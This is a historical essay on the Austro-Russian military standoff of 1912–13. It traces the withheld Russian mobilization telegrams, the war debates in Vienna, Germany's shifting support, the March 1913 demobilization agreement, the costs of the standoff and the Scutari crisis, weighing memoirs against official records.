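Both governments hid their measures, and rumours spread across Europe. *Powers' Movements Cause Disquiet* (The New York Times, 1912), a report from London, noted that the most alarming stories came from places far from the supposed mobilizations. News of Russian activity came from Vienna and news of Austrian preparations from Berlin, while a report from Prague said that Germany had recalled 180,000 reservists for five army corps. The reporter thought the strict Austro-Hungarian censorship was itself significant.

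The next day, a correspondent who had just left Vienna reported in The New York Times' *Alarmed By Russian Activity* (1912) that newspapers faced severe penalties for mentioning the government's military measures. The authorities had seized the first edition of the socialist *Arbeiter-Zeitung*, apparently because it alluded to military preparations, and the next edition appeared with blank spaces. The censors prevented press reports as detailed as those of 1908, but readers could infer from the blank spaces that the army was doing something.

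The same dispatch mentioned reports in Vienna that Russia was concentrating large forces, although Russia had not mobilized. People in Russia also exaggerated the Austro-Hungarian measures. The poet Alexander Blok wrote in his diary that a relative had told him the Austrians had mobilized eight frontier corps. In December a villager in Vologda province wrote that Austria had 800,000 soldiers ready to fight. Gusev cites both remarks as evidence of the public mood. They do not show what the Russian staff believed, and the staff had better sources, including a paid informant in the Austro-Hungarian army known as Agent No. 25. Many historians identify him as Colonel Alfred Redl, chief of staff of the corps in Prague, though the evidence is circumstantial.

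Governments run a risk when they act immediately on exaggerated reports, but Austria-Hungary responded slowly to those it received about Serbia in 1908. In 1912 it again took only measures short of mobilization. The Tsar came closer to mobilizing, but withdrew the order.

### The telegrams of 22 November

On 22 November Nicholas II met the commanders of the Warsaw and Kiev military districts and decided on a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. The army would mobilize the whole Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district, and prepare for mobilization in the Odessa district. The war ministry had the telegrams ready, but the Tsar held them back because he wanted to see his senior ministers first. On 23 November he received Kokovtsov, the foreign minister Sazonov, Sukhomlinov and a few others at his palace outside St Petersburg.

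The best-known account of the meeting comes from Kokovtsov's memoir *Out of My Past*. According to Kokovtsov, neither he nor Sazonov knew about the decision until the Tsar announced it. Nicholas explained that he was acting only against Austria-Hungary and had no intention of mobilizing against Germany. He counted on the support of the German emperor, William II.

Kokovtsov answered that Russia could not separate the two allies in this way, because Germany would stand by Austria-Hungary. He said that whatever Russia called the measure, it would still be a mobilization and its opponents would respond with war, and that Russia had no right to act without consulting France. Sazonov supported him. Kokovtsov then proposed that the Tsar use his legal power to keep the oldest conscripts for another six months, which would strengthen the army without a mobilization. Nicholas agreed and withdrew the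 order.

The geography supported Kokovtsov, because the Warsaw district bordered Germany as well as Austria-Hungary. Of the 260,000 men Janin counted in the Warsaw and Vilna districts, only about 50,000 faced Austria-Hungary, while 140,000 stood along the Niemen and Vistula, opposite Germany. German officers could hardly have ignored a call-up in Warsaw, even though the Tsar said it did not concern them.

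The plan also fitted badly with the generals' own preparations for war. According to Sergeev, they had agreed in March 1912 on a deployment with two variants. Russia would send either four armies against Austria-Hungary and two against Germany, or three against each. Both variants assumed that Russia would fight the two powers together. A mobilization confined to the districts facing Austria-Hungary risked provoking Germany while leaving much of the German front at peacetime strength. Luntinen concludes that Sukhomlinov proposed to mobilize against Austria-Hungary without thinking about how Germany would react.

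The Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, Blasius Schemua, was in Berlin on 22 November to see his German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke. Officials there told the press that the visit was routine, but Moltke privately assured Schemua of German support in a war with Russia. This assurance makes Kokovtsov's warning more credible than the Tsar's hope for William II's help, though it does not prove that Germany would have mobilized as soon as the Russian telegrams went out.

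Kokovtsov argued a version of the claim that mobilization leads automatically to war, and in November 1912 that belief kept Russia from mobilizing. A minister who thought Russia could mobilize and still negotiate would have had less reason to object to the telegrams. Russia never sent them, so his prediction was not tested. The episode does show that a government could withdraw a mobilization after its generals had prepared the orders and its ruler had approved them. The Tsar could do this easily because no reservist had yet left home and no foreign government had to respond.

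Kokovtsov might have found it harder to persuade the Tsar if Austria-Hungary had already attacked Serbia, which Vienna was then considering. Sazonov warned that such an attack would arouse Russian public opinion, which the government would have difficulty restraining. Izvolsky, the former foreign minister and by then ambassador in Paris, also thought the government could hardly resist public opinion, even though it was determined to stay out of war. Gusev finds Russian society more inclined to war than the government was, though more out of national pride than concern for Serbia. But some of the police reports he cites describe workers in the capital as largely indifferent, while many in Moscow said they were willing to fight Austria.

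### How far the records support Kokovtsov

Kokovtsov wrote his memoir in exile, after the war and revolution had destroyed the state he served. He had good reason to present himself as the man who had saved the peace. He also disliked Sukhomlinov, whom he portrays as careless enough to have planned to go abroad on the day of the meeting. His account therefore needs checking against documents from the time.

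In his memoir, Kokovtsov writes that on 23 November he proposed retaining the conscripts as an alternative to mobilization. But the men due for release that autumn were probably still in the ranks by 13 November (31 October by the Russian calendar), when Ivan Tolstoy, a former education minister, wrote in his diary that the army was growing, beyond doubt because of the Balkans. Kokovtsov may have turned a temporary delay into a fixed extension of six months, or claimed credit for a measure that the army had already taken.

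The journals of the Council of Ministers raise a different question. Gusev sets them against the memoir and presents them as a somewhat different version of the same events. In the journals, Sukhomlinov wrote to Kokovtsov on 22 November about the need for military preparations. Kokovtsov informed the Tsar on the 24th, and a meeting with Nicholas followed. Sazonov warned there that a mobilization would only worsen relations with Austria-Hungary and encourage Serbia to be less yielding. The ministers then decided on lesser measures:

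- The army would begin buying horses.
- Guards on the bridges would be reinforced.
- Cavalry units would move closer to the Austro-Hungarian border.

They postponed the mobilization measures and left open whether to begin them later, depending on how the situation developed.

If these dates also follow the Russian calendar, Sukhomlinov wrote on 5 December and Kokovtsov saw the Tsar on the 7th, two weeks after the telegrams were ready. The journals would then describe a second attempt by the war minister, which the civilians again reduced to smaller steps. This seems more likely than a single meeting that Kokovtsov misremembered. In the memoir, the Tsar announces a decision to his ministers, whereas in the journals Kokovtsov brings him a written request. The dating is still uncertain because Gusev puts the meeting in the memoir on 19 November, which does not match the usual date of 23 November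 in either calendar.

Sazonov's memoirs do not resolve the problem. He placed the dispute in the first half of 1913, and Gusev thinks he confused it with the Scutari crisis of that spring. But the sources agree that the war ministry wanted to begin mobilizing, that Kokovtsov and Sazonov opposed it, and that Russia did not mobilize. If there were two attempts, it is misleading to say that the ministers saved the peace in one morning, because the danger returned within a fortnight.

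The smaller measures also carried risks. Guards on bridges protect the railways that a mobilization needs, and cavalry near a border can screen an army's own deployment or disrupt the enemy's. In 1891 the Russian general who negotiated the alliance with France planned to send cavalry across the frontier at once to delay the enemy's mobilization. An Austro-Hungarian officer who knew of such ideas would have struggled to see the cavalry transfer as purely defensive. But the ministers could reverse these steps more easily than a general call-up, and the steps did not start a timetable for war.

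### French encouragement and restraint

France had an interest in being consulted because a Russian mobilization could oblige it to mobilize too under the convention of 1892. Raymond Poincaré, the prime minister in 1912, offered Russia more support than France had given it over Bosnia. In November he told Izvolsky that France would fight if Germany supported Austria-Hungary in a war against Russia. Critics have accused him of extending a defensive alliance against Germany to cover a quarrel in the Balkans.

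In January 1912 Matton, the French military attaché in St Petersburg, discussed a possible Balkan war with the Russian chief of staff, Yakov Zhilinsky. Matton reported that it would be "rather advantageous for France" if war with Germany began in this way, because Russia would take up arms first and be ahead in its mobilization, and Germany might send more of its troops east. He also wanted the war to come before Russia turned its attention to China, Japan or the Ottoman Empire, where its new strength would be of no use to France. Conrad made a similar argument for preventive war in Vienna. Luntinen finds that Matton's report had no influence on the crisis.

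Stojić (2015), in *France and the Balkan Wars (1912‒1913)*, argues from French diplomatic papers that the French government wanted to keep the fighting inside the Balkans and postpone a general war until France was fully ready. For this reason France and Britain tried to keep Russia out of a direct confrontation with Austria-Hungary. Neither was willing to go to war over a Serbian port. Luntinen counts French restraint, Russia's weakness and German pressure on Austria-Hungary among the reasons the crisis did not end in war. In August 1911 the Russian general staff had told the French that its army would not be fully able to fight again until 1913.

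Poincaré's promise and the French wish for delay were compatible. France would support Russia if Germany attacked, because it needed Russia as an ally, but it did not want Russia to provoke an attack. The promise may have made Russia's generals more confident, but it did not persuade the civilian ministers to mobilize. On 23 November Kokovtsov used the alliance as an argument against mobilizing.

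### Did a Russian mobilization order still mean war?

Boisdeffre and Alexander III had agreed in 1892 that mobilization meant war. Russian staff officers reportedly abandoned this idea in November 1912. In the 1920s, historians writing about responsibility for the First World War quoted minutes dated 21 November in which a Russian military commission dropped the rule that an order to mobilize was also an order to open hostilities. If the report is correct, the officers made the change two days before the Tsar met his ministers.

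The change would have removed one condition for automatic war, since Russian commanders could have mobilized and then waited at the frontier for a separate order to attack. It would not necessarily have made mobilization safer. According to the quoted minutes, the officers wanted to use negotiations as cover and finish concentrating the army while the enemy still hoped for peace. An opponent who knew this would have had good reason to distrust any Russian offer to keep talking after a call-up. Sergeev's account of Russian planning does not mention the change, so it is reported but not established. On 23 November, Kokovtsov still argued as if mobilization meant war.

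The rules for the stage before mobilization are better documented. In May 1912 a commission under General Alexander Lukomsky, who headed the General Staff's mobilization department, finished a draft regulation on a "period preparatory to war". It was based on the assumption that a period of diplomatic tension, long or short, always comes before the fighting. The draft set out for the first time how Russia would decide that such a period had begun. The ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable. An extraordinary cabinet meeting would then examine their decision and send it to the emperor for approval.

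The regulation was still a draft in November, when Nicholas decided the matter with his generals before hearing from the foreign minister and the head of the government. He approved the regulation on 15 March 1913.

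## December 1912 to March 1913: Vienna decides against war and both armies send men home

After Nicholas II held back the mobilization telegrams in November 1912, the most likely cause of a general war was an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia. Russia would not promise to fight for a Serbian port, but it might well fight if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia. In early December, those who wanted to invade seemed to be winning in Vienna. On 7 December Francis Joseph agreed to make the two southernmost corps ready for war, and on 11 December he reappointed Conrad as chief of the General Staff.

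### The decision in Vienna

Even Franz Ferdinand, who usually opposed Conrad's calls for war, now wanted to act (Kronenbitter, in *Imperien, Nationen, Regionen*, ed. Wirsching and Čubar'jan, 2018). Early in December he gave Prince Gottfried Hohenlohe, a diplomat and former soldier, instructions for a mission to St Petersburg. Hohenlohe was to show firmness so that the Russians would stay out of a war against Serbia. Before the end of the month Franz Ferdinand realized that Germany would not support a confrontation with Russia, and he returned to his usual view that Serbia was not worth the risk.

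Conrad had regained his post, but Francis Joseph refused to take further military steps. According to Rauchensteiner in *The First World War*, Berchtold strongly supported the Emperor. Austria-Hungary accepted British foreign secretary Edward Grey's proposal for a conference in London. In mid-December, the great powers' ambassadors began to discuss Albania and the Serbian port there.

The generals tried again on 23 December. Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia-Herzegovina, had asked to call up every reservist and militiaman in his two corps districts, although the Emperor had already refused part of the request on the 7th. Conrad and the new war minister, Alexander Krobatin, supported Potiorek. The foreign ministry's record, *Besprechung der gemeinsamen Minister, Wien, 24. Dezember 1912*, notes that both generals wanted an aggressive policy because they hoped a successful war would settle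 the South Slav question for good. Leon von Biliński, the joint Austro-Hungarian finance minister, who was also responsible for Bosnia, thought the ministers could not overrule a governor who had to answer for the safety of his provinces.

Berchtold alone refused. He said that tension had eased, that Serbia was not planning an attack, and that Potiorek already had enough troops to keep order. He argued that foreign governments were misreading the military measures in the south as a sign of aggression, which weakened a favourable diplomatic position. He had spent three months isolating Serbia through moderation, and if he suddenly reversed that policy, Austria-Hungary's allies might object and leave it isolated instead. In his corrections to the draft, he added that Austria-Hungary could not attack Serbia without a tangible reason that European public opinion would understand. His objections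 concerned timing and support, and he said openly that force might still become necessary before the Balkan conflict ended.

### Germany promises support and withdraws it

In November the war party in Vienna had good reason to expect German help. John Röhl, the biographer of William II, set out the evidence in a roundtable with Levy, Mulligan and colleagues. The German emperor opposed any intervention until 9 November, but his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and foreign office head, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, changed his mind. On 19 November Kiderlen told Vienna that it could count on Germany in a war with Russia. On 28 November Bethmann told the prime ministers of the south German states that Germany was close to a "possible mobilisation". On 2 December he told the German parliament that Germany would stand by Austria-Hungary if its ally had to fight for its position as a great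 power.

Britain responded quickly. On 3 December Lord Haldane, speaking for Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain could hardly stay out of a European war that began with an Austrian invasion of Serbia, and that it would not let Germany crush France. Grey added the next day that Russia could not accept a second humiliation like the one in 1909 and would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia.

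On Sunday 8 December, after reading the ambassador's report, William II summoned his senior generals and admirals to a meeting at the palace in Berlin, which Bethmann did not attend. Moltke, the chief of staff, wanted "war the sooner the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up the German fleet, asked for a delay of a year and a half. By then Germany would have widened the canal between the North Sea and the Baltic for its largest battleships.

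Röhl argues that the men at the palace meeting withdrew the support Germany had promised Vienna, which kept Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia three days later. In his view, German leaders had for four weeks been ready to fight France and Russia if Russia joined an Austro-Serbian war, but retreated once they understood that Britain would intervene. He thinks Europe came very close to a world war. Unlike the German historian Fritz Fischer, he does not claim that the meeting set a date for a later war.

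At the same roundtable the historian Thomas Otte doubted that the meeting mattered so much. Bethmann dismissed it as the Kaiser "playing war again", Germany made no systematic preparations for war afterwards, and the German and Austro-Hungarian governments did not coordinate their plans. Rauchensteiner quotes an American historian who considered the talk in Berlin almost meaningless compared with the discussions in Vienna.

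Part of the dispute concerns the diary of Admiral Georg von Müller, who attended the meeting and wrote that its result "amounted to almost nothing". Röhl replies that the editor of the published diary falsified this passage. In the original, Müller went on to complain that Moltke had not proposed an ultimatum to France or Russia. The full entry shows that Müller was disappointed because he wanted war, but also that the meeting did not order one.

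Germany's November promises to support Vienna are well documented, since Kiderlen, Bethmann and Moltke made them separately. There is also good evidence that Germany then drew back. Franz Ferdinand noticed the change in December. Kiderlen boasted that Germany had brought Austria-Hungary to reason and saved the peace, and complained to his sister about "the stupid Austrians, who never know exactly what they want".

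Röhl's reading is weakest on Vienna. A war required an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia, and the two men who would have had to decide on it, Francis Joseph and Berchtold, were resisting even measures short of an attack. On 23 December, Berchtold mentioned the allies' likely objections as one of several reasons. Still, Kronenbitter also concludes that fear of the Russian army alone was not enough to force Austria-Hungary to de-escalate, and that Germany's retreat was decisive. German restraint may therefore have preserved the peace, even if the palace meeting was only a small part of that restraint.

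### Serbia gives up the port, and Conrad plans for March

The London conference gave Austria-Hungary most of what it wanted. On 4 January 1913 Berchtold told his colleagues that the ambassadors had decided in its favour and that pressure from all the great powers had forced Serbia to give up its claim to a port. Conrad despised the conference and thought that France, Russia and Britain were making concessions only to postpone a European war until their armies were ready. But even he acknowledges in the third volume of *Aus meiner Dienstzeit* (1922) that they met most of Austria-Hungary's wishes.

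But Serbian troops were still on the Albanian coast, and the new state had no agreed borders. Berchtold wanted a large Albania that could survive on its own, while Russia wanted a small one. According to the minutes, *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 4. Jänner 1913*, he refused to reduce the army's measures yet, because Serbia would conclude that Austria-Hungary had lost interest. The Austrian finance minister, Wenzel von Zaleski, asked who would remove the Serbs if they would not leave peacefully. Berchtold answered that the powers intended to press Belgrade together, but that Austria-Hungary, as the power most directly concerned, had to be prepared in case that failed.

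Conrad wanted to use the waiting period to prepare an attack. In a memorandum of 20 January he proposed ordering mobilization against Serbia on 1 March and beginning operations in mid-March. If Russia intervened, the army could still redirect the necessary forces to Galicia during the first week of mobilization. Austria-Hungary would then also have to mobilize against Russia immediately, which would bring in Romania and Germany.

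He again argued that Austria-Hungary should fight before the military balance got worse. He counted 197 divisions for Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Romania, against 216 for the Triple Entente and the Balkan states he expected to join it. On 25 January, after a coup in Constantinople made renewed fighting likely, he added that a Russian intervention in Turkey's Asian provinces would give Austria-Hungary another opportunity.

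Conrad persuaded none of the men whose support he needed. On 9 January Berchtold, the foreign minister, questioned whether Germany would join a war with Russia and said that Austria-Hungary would gain "nothing but prestige" from a war. Conrad also discovered that Berchtold thought the army could cross the Serbian border at once with sufficient forces, and had to explain that it needed considerable time. On 13 January Francis Joseph told Conrad that a Russian intervention could lead to a general war. Four days later the diplomat Count Szápáry returned from Berlin with the impression that neither William II nor Bethmann wanted to fight.

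On 26 January another diplomat, Gyula von Szilassy, argued in front of Berchtold that the Serbian question could wait a year. Russia would certainly fight, he said, and an Austro-Hungarian victory might bring down the Tsar and put a more dangerous revolutionary regime in his place. Berchtold seemed to agree, although Conrad had assured Potiorek the day before that the foreign minister was inclined towards war. When Conrad appealed to the Emperor again on 3 February, Francis Joseph replied that rulers also had a duty to preserve peace.

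Conrad's wish to justify himself hardly reduces the value of these conversations as evidence, because they show that he failed to win the argument. His staff's new war plans came into force on 1 March, a month earlier than usual, but the Emperor did not order a mobilization.

### The Hohenlohe mission

By late January the ambassadors had been meeting for six weeks and both armies were still at increased strength. Francis Joseph decided to write personally to the Tsar. He proposed sending Prince Hohenlohe with the letter, and Berchtold readily agreed. According to the magazine Mental Floss, Hohenlohe had spent five years in St Petersburg as military attaché and had become a personal friend of Nicholas II. He left Vienna on 1 February.

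Before leaving, Hohenlohe reported to Franz Ferdinand, who in the two months since December had changed the purpose of his mission from preparing a war to preventing one. Hohenlohe repeated his December instructions. According to a story that went round the foreign ministry and that Berchtold recorded in his diary, the archduke was horrified and exclaimed that the mission was entirely peaceful and that Hohenlohe must on no account present the Russians with an either-or choice.

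Newspapers guessed at the contents of the letter. *International Situation* (1913), in the New Zealand Times, carried a cable reporting that Francis Joseph was seeking mutual disarmament because the current situation kept Europe in constant unease. Official statements afterwards were more modest. *Austria and Russia* (1913), in the same newspaper, reported that on 14 February the semi-official Vienna paper *Fremdenblatt* announced that Hohenlohe had kept political disagreements from damaging relations between the two courts. *Fremdenblatt* also expressed the hope that there was nothing left to quarrel about, now that the Balkans belonged to the Balkan peoples.

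The Tsar's reply was less friendly. According to a later cable in the New Zealand Times, Nicholas recalled the long friendship between the two countries, then complained about Austro-Hungarian conduct in recent years and firmly promised to support the Slavs. He nevertheless expected the two governments to find a way to keep the peace.

Neither army had begun to send men home by then, and the governments still disagreed about Albania. On 12 February Hohenlohe wrote to warn Franz Ferdinand that the Russian leadership was prepared to fight Austria-Hungary, which strengthened the archduke's case against Conrad. Hohenlohe's mission also opened direct talks between Vienna and St Petersburg, while the ambassadors in London continued to argue about towns and borders.

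### The agreement of 11 March 1913

The two governments had strengthened their armies in different ways, so they could not just cancel identical measures. Austria-Hungary had added about 40,000 reservists in Galicia, while Russia had kept a conscript class nearly ten times as large, spread across its empire. Sazonov had made the negotiation harder by officially denying that Russia had increased its forces in the western districts, which Austro-Hungarian military intelligence knew to be false. On the Austro-Hungarian side, Conrad resisted the diplomats' demands to reduce the frontier corps.

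Austria-Hungary also had reservists on two frontiers. Those in Galicia faced Russia, while those in Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia were there to put pressure on Serbia and Montenegro. Berchtold could offer to release the reservists in Galicia without easing that pressure.

On 11 March the two governments jointly announced the reduction. According to Erik Sass's popular history *Austria-Hungary and Russia Stand Down* (2013), Austria-Hungary would demobilize in Galicia and Russia would send its oldest class home. A Vienna dispatch in the New York Times article *Mediation Accepted By Balkan Allies* (1913) reported that the agreement covered only the Russian frontier. The army's supporters in Vienna insisted that it could not spare any of the reservists facing Serbia.

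| Power | Released | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Reservists with the three corps in Galicia | Reservists with the two corps in Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia, who stayed in readiness for about nine months in all |
| Russia | The oldest conscript class, due for discharge in autumn 1912 | Its normal peacetime army |

Russia released far more men than Austria-Hungary, but the timing made the exchange less unequal. By March, the recruits who had joined in autumn 1912 had trained for several months, so the Russian army could spare its oldest soldiers more easily than in November. If Kokovtsov was right that the Tsar could hold these soldiers for an extra six months, they were due to leave in April or May anyway, and Russia was giving up a measure that was about to expire. Austria-Hungary released men whom it could recall within about a week.

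The agreement on troops accompanied a bargain over Albania. Sass describes a single settlement in which Scutari and the port of Durazzo went to Albania, while Austria-Hungary let Serbia have the inland towns of Dibra and Jakova. Rauchensteiner describes separate steps, with the ambassadors deciding on 11 March that Scutari belonged to Albania and Berchtold then offering Jakova on condition that the Serbs and Montenegrins stop killing people in the disputed areas. By Rauchensteiner's account, Austria-Hungary and Russia reduced their armies before they had finished dividing the territory.

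Each government had to use its own attachés, consuls and agents to check whether the other kept its word. Russia was better placed to do this because it had a paid informant in the Austro-Hungarian army. According to Kronenbitter, Austria-Hungary had little money for spying on Russia, and Colonel Redl's treason had helped the Russians break up its networks. But its intelligence service had detected the Russian build-up despite Sazonov's denial. It could probably also detect the release of a conscript class, which sent hundreds of thousands of men home by train to villages all over the empire.

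A few regiments near the border could have held men back unnoticed. But the Russian staff estimated that both armies needed about two weeks to mobilize, so a few thousand hidden soldiers would have gained little in the first days. Each government could therefore send its men home without perfect information about the other.

### What the standoff cost

Austria-Hungary's finance ministers had warned about the cost of war before the crisis peaked. At a meeting recorded in *Ministerbesprechung, Budapest, 18. November 1912*, the Austrian finance minister, Zaleski, calculated that the monarchy could raise enough money for two or three months of fighting at best. His Hungarian colleague, János Teleszky, put the cost of a general mobilization at more than 2 billion crowns in the first three months. The central bank could legally issue only about another 1.25 billion in notes, so the government would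 have to suspend the banking law before the army had finished deploying. The other ministers agreed that finance had to be an essential factor in the decision, though foreign policy and military needs came first.

In January, Krobatin's departments first asked for 271 million crowns to pay for the measures short of war. He reduced this to 190 million, the latest reinforcements raised it to 201 million, and he cut it to 170 million under questioning. The navy needed another 25 million. These were one-time payments for items such as guns, ammunition and equipment, and did not include the running cost of feeding and paying the men.

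Teleszky complained that he had expected about 80 million and that the army was using the crisis to make up for years of neglect. The list included road building that would take years. Months earlier, he said, the previous war minister had claimed that the army was completely ready. Hungary could barely cover its share until March, and the capital markets of France, Britain and Russia were closed to Austria-Hungary. Teleszky said that a finance minister who had to accept such bills after the fact was no more than a paymaster, and he announced that he would eventually resign.

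In *The First World War*, Rauchensteiner puts the final cost at 309 million crowns, or nine months of the military budget. Williamson's estimate is slightly higher, at almost a year's budget. The army had grown from about 415,000 men to 620,000. To pay for this, the government borrowed in New York in December 1912 for two years on expensive terms. If the January figures cover the same measures, about 195 million of the 309 million crowns went on one-time purchases and only about 114 million on keeping the extra men, so sending the reservists home would have stopped the smaller part of the expense.

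Russia's costs are harder to compare. In November Sukhomlinov obtained 63 million roubles, worth about 160 million crowns at the two currencies' official gold values, or roughly half the Austro-Hungarian total. But he had requested that money to strengthen the front, so it does not show what Russia spent on keeping a conscript class in service for several extra months.

Officials in Vienna disagreed about the expense. Teleszky wanted the government to spend less. Biliński told him on 4 January that the monarchy had to pay if it wished to remain a great power, and that a war might be cheaper than the present situation. His colleagues' figures contradict this, at least for a war involving Russia, because three months of general mobilization would have cost more than six times as much as the whole standoff. A short campaign against Serbia alone would have cost less, but the government could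 not be sure of limiting a war to Serbia.

Conrad tried to use the economic damage to justify war. In his January memorandum he suggested telling the other powers that trade was depressed across Europe because a small state had started a war and then made excessive demands. The Balkan Wars had ruined firms that exported to the region and badly hurt the textile and paper industries. Rauchensteiner reports in *The First World War* that a growing number of middle-class Austrians thought only a war could end the slump.

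There is less evidence that the reservists themselves put pressure on the government. On 21 December Conrad wrote to the war ministry about nationalist and socialist propaganda that he feared was undermining the army. He accused officials, teachers and priests, but did not report that reservists had refused to serve.

Cost probably made war with Russia less attractive, since Zaleski told Conrad again early in February that the monarchy could pay for only two months of fighting. But cost does not explain when the men went home, because the government was paying for reservists in both Galicia and Bosnia, and in March it released only those in Galicia, where it had reached an understanding with Russia. It kept paying for the men on the Serbian and Montenegrin borders until well into the summer.

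## The Scutari crisis and the October ultimatum of 1913

The reservists whom Austria-Hungary kept in the south after March 1913 faced Montenegro as well as Serbia. Montenegro had been besieging Scutari, the chief town of northern Albania, since October 1912. Its king, Nikola I, would not accept that the great powers had given the town to Albania. In May 1913 Austria-Hungary called up more men to force him out of Scutari, and in October it sent Serbia an ultimatum to remove its troops from Albania. Both states withdrew without fighting Austria-Hungary.

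### The siege and the naval demonstration

The Ottoman garrison had about 12,000 soldiers (Kasmi 2018, *Scutari crisis*), and some 10,000 Albanian volunteers fought beside them under Essad Pasha Toptani. Serbia sent troops and guns to help the Montenegrins. On 22 March the ambassadors in London confirmed that Scutari belonged to Albania. Nikola ignored them, so the powers blockaded the coast from the Montenegrin port of Antivari to the mouth of the Drin. Austria-Hungary provided the largest squadron, with three battleships, a small cruiser and two torpedo boats. Italy and Britain sent two ships each, and France and Germany one each.

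Russia sent no ships to the joint fleet but agreed to the blockade, partly to restrain Austria-Hungary. In early April its foreign ministry said Russia wanted to keep Austria-Hungary from crushing Montenegro and from acting alone in a way that might give it a protectorate over Albania. Conrad reproduces the statement through a report from Paris.

The powers' naval blockade could do little to stop a siege on land. The Austro-Hungarian war minister, Krobatin, complained that Serbia had landed soldiers and supplies, and a Russian steamer had landed ammunition, before the powers extended the blockade south to Durazzo. Serbia withdrew from the siege on 10 April. 1914-1918-Online's *Prochaska affair* attributes this to pressure from Austria-Hungary and the other powers, while *The First World War* emphasizes Serbia's fear of a war with Bulgaria, its recent ally.

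Scutari fell anyway on 23 April. Essad Pasha, who had taken over the defence after arranging the murder of the Ottoman commander, surrendered the town under a secret agreement with the Montenegrins. They let him march away with his men and weapons and promised to support his ambition to rule Albania. Nikola soon proclaimed Scutari his capital.

The powers could not agree on how to remove King Nicholas of Montenegro from Scutari. On 25 April the London conference refused Berchtold's request for a naval bombardment, according to Mental Floss' *Austria-Hungary Mobilizes Against Montenegro*, and the British cabinet ruled out landing troops. The Italian ambassador in London suggested paying Montenegro compensation, according to the Tirana Observatory (2020). On 28 April Austria-Hungary told the conference that it reserved the right to enforce Europe's decision by whatever measures were necessary.

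### A plan in which mobilization would have meant war

Until then the General Staff had no finished plan for fighting Montenegro alone. The new plan, Case M, required mobilizing the 13th Corps, in Croatia, and the two southernmost corps. On 26 April Conrad told Francis Joseph that 50 battalions, about 50,000 men, would be available for the attack. He preferred to mobilize against Serbia at the same time, but the Emperor wanted to begin with Montenegro and see what Serbia did.

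Conrad answered that Serbia was already mobilized, and that its 20,000 men in the Sanjak could be outside Sarajevo before Austria-Hungary was ready. This argument for moving first did not persuade the Emperor to mobilize against Serbia. The danger was also smaller than Conrad suggested. The British military attaché in Belgrade, who had just spent three weeks with the Serbian troops in Albania, thought Serbia would not fight for Montenegro. If Serbia moved troops out of Macedonia, Bulgaria would seize the territory both countries claimed.

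As in his January memorandum, Conrad assumed that Vienna would have several days after ordering mobilization to see what Russia did, because the trains carrying troops to the frontier would not leave until the sixth day.

The leaders in Vienna did not intend to use those days to accept a settlement. On 30 April Conrad said that once the order had gone out, Austria-Hungary should no longer accept a Montenegrin retreat, and the Emperor replied, "Of course." Two days later Krobatin explained to a ministers' meeting that if Nikola gave in after the mobilization, the monarchy would have spent a billion crowns and achieved almost nothing, according to the minutes in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 2. Mai 1913*. He proposed a 48-hour ultimatum, then the mobilization of the three corps, then war even if Montenegro yielded. Under this plan mobilization would have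 led to war because the ministers wanted something in return for the money, not because the railways or the enemy forced them to fight.

They disagreed about what that return should be. Conrad wanted to annex Montenegro, and Biliński, the joint finance minister, wanted to extend the war to Serbia and end its independence. Berchtold wanted Nikola out of Scutari because he feared that Albania could not survive without the town, and that Montenegro would later take the nearby harbour of San Giovanni di Medua and let Serbia use it.

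Berchtold hoped to act together with Italy, partly to avoid having a hostile neighbour behind Austria-Hungary if Russia intervened. Italy would consider this only if the operation waited until all hope of a peaceful solution had gone and did not touch Montenegrin territory. Conrad considered the second condition impossible, because his troops would have to cross Montenegro to attack the Tarabosh, the fortified height above Scutari. A well-placed Italian told the Austro-Hungarian attaché in Rome that a joint campaign would cause a revolution in Italy. The attaché concluded that the Italian government hoped Austria-Hungary would attack alone, so that Italy could stand aside.

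### The call-up of 3 May

On 2 May the ministers agreed to call up the Bosnian and Herzegovinian reservists and approved 12.9 million crowns for horses and 5 million for the naval base at Cattaro. They did not order Case M, and they postponed further measures. Francis Joseph ordered the call-up on 3 May. Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia-Herzegovina, had wanted it since December.

The call-up involved 48,000 men but added little fighting strength. Biliński told the meeting that the army considered 30,000 of them unreliable and would send them to other parts of the monarchy. The rest would work as medical orderlies, lead pack animals or do similar work. Conrad wanted the men in the army's hands before an invasion or a revolt put them out of reach. The railways were another reason to call them up early. Bosnia had narrow-gauge lines and few wagons, and if the army waited for a full mobilization,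 the railways would have to carry these men out while bringing other troops in. Calling them up first would make a later mobilization faster, which made the move look threatening from Montenegro.

On the day of the meeting, the Bosnian government issued emergency decrees that restricted the press, public meetings, travel and the possession of weapons, temporarily placed civilians under military courts, and regulated carrier pigeons. Krobatin had also cancelled all leave and obtained permission to call up the reserve officers assigned to Bosnia.

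Mental Floss dates the mobilization of divisions in Bosnia to 29 April. Ministers met that day, but their only known decision was to buy horses and pack animals, and on 2 May they were still debating whether to mobilize the three corps. Two of these corps had been at higher strength since December, so a newspaper reader could easily have thought the new mobilization began earlier than it did.

The government stopped short of calling up the militia in Dalmatia. Count Karl Stürgkh, the Austrian prime minister, said the province was already suffering economically from the measures of the winter. He said he would agree at once if someone could guarantee war within days, but that otherwise his whole cabinet would have to resign over a hasty and perhaps unnecessary call-up. A false alarm could therefore damage a government politically. This risk made ministers more careful about ordering a mobilization,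 but it also gave them a reason to go through with one they had ordered.

Teleszky, the Hungarian finance minister, again opposed a larger war. He said the crisis had already cost more than 500 million crowns and that Case M would add 330 million. The first figure is well above Rauchensteiner's total for the military measures, perhaps because it includes other spending. Teleszky warned that a war with Serbia would wreck the currency, and that Russia would attack when it saw how weak the monarchy had become. Biliński and the Austrian finance minister, Zaleski, expected Russia to stay out, though Zaleski added that nobody could know where events would lead after the first shot.

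### Why Nikola gave way

On 4 May Nikola announced that he would leave Scutari unconditionally. *The First World War* dates the announcement to 2 May, the day of the ministers' meeting, and attributes it to the Austro-Hungarian measures. If that date were right, the king could hardly have been reacting to the call-up. The later date is more convincing because Kasmi also gives it and Conrad describes receiving the news from Montenegro that day. Nikola asked Vienna to delay any planned action by 48 hours, so he clearly thought an attack was possible.

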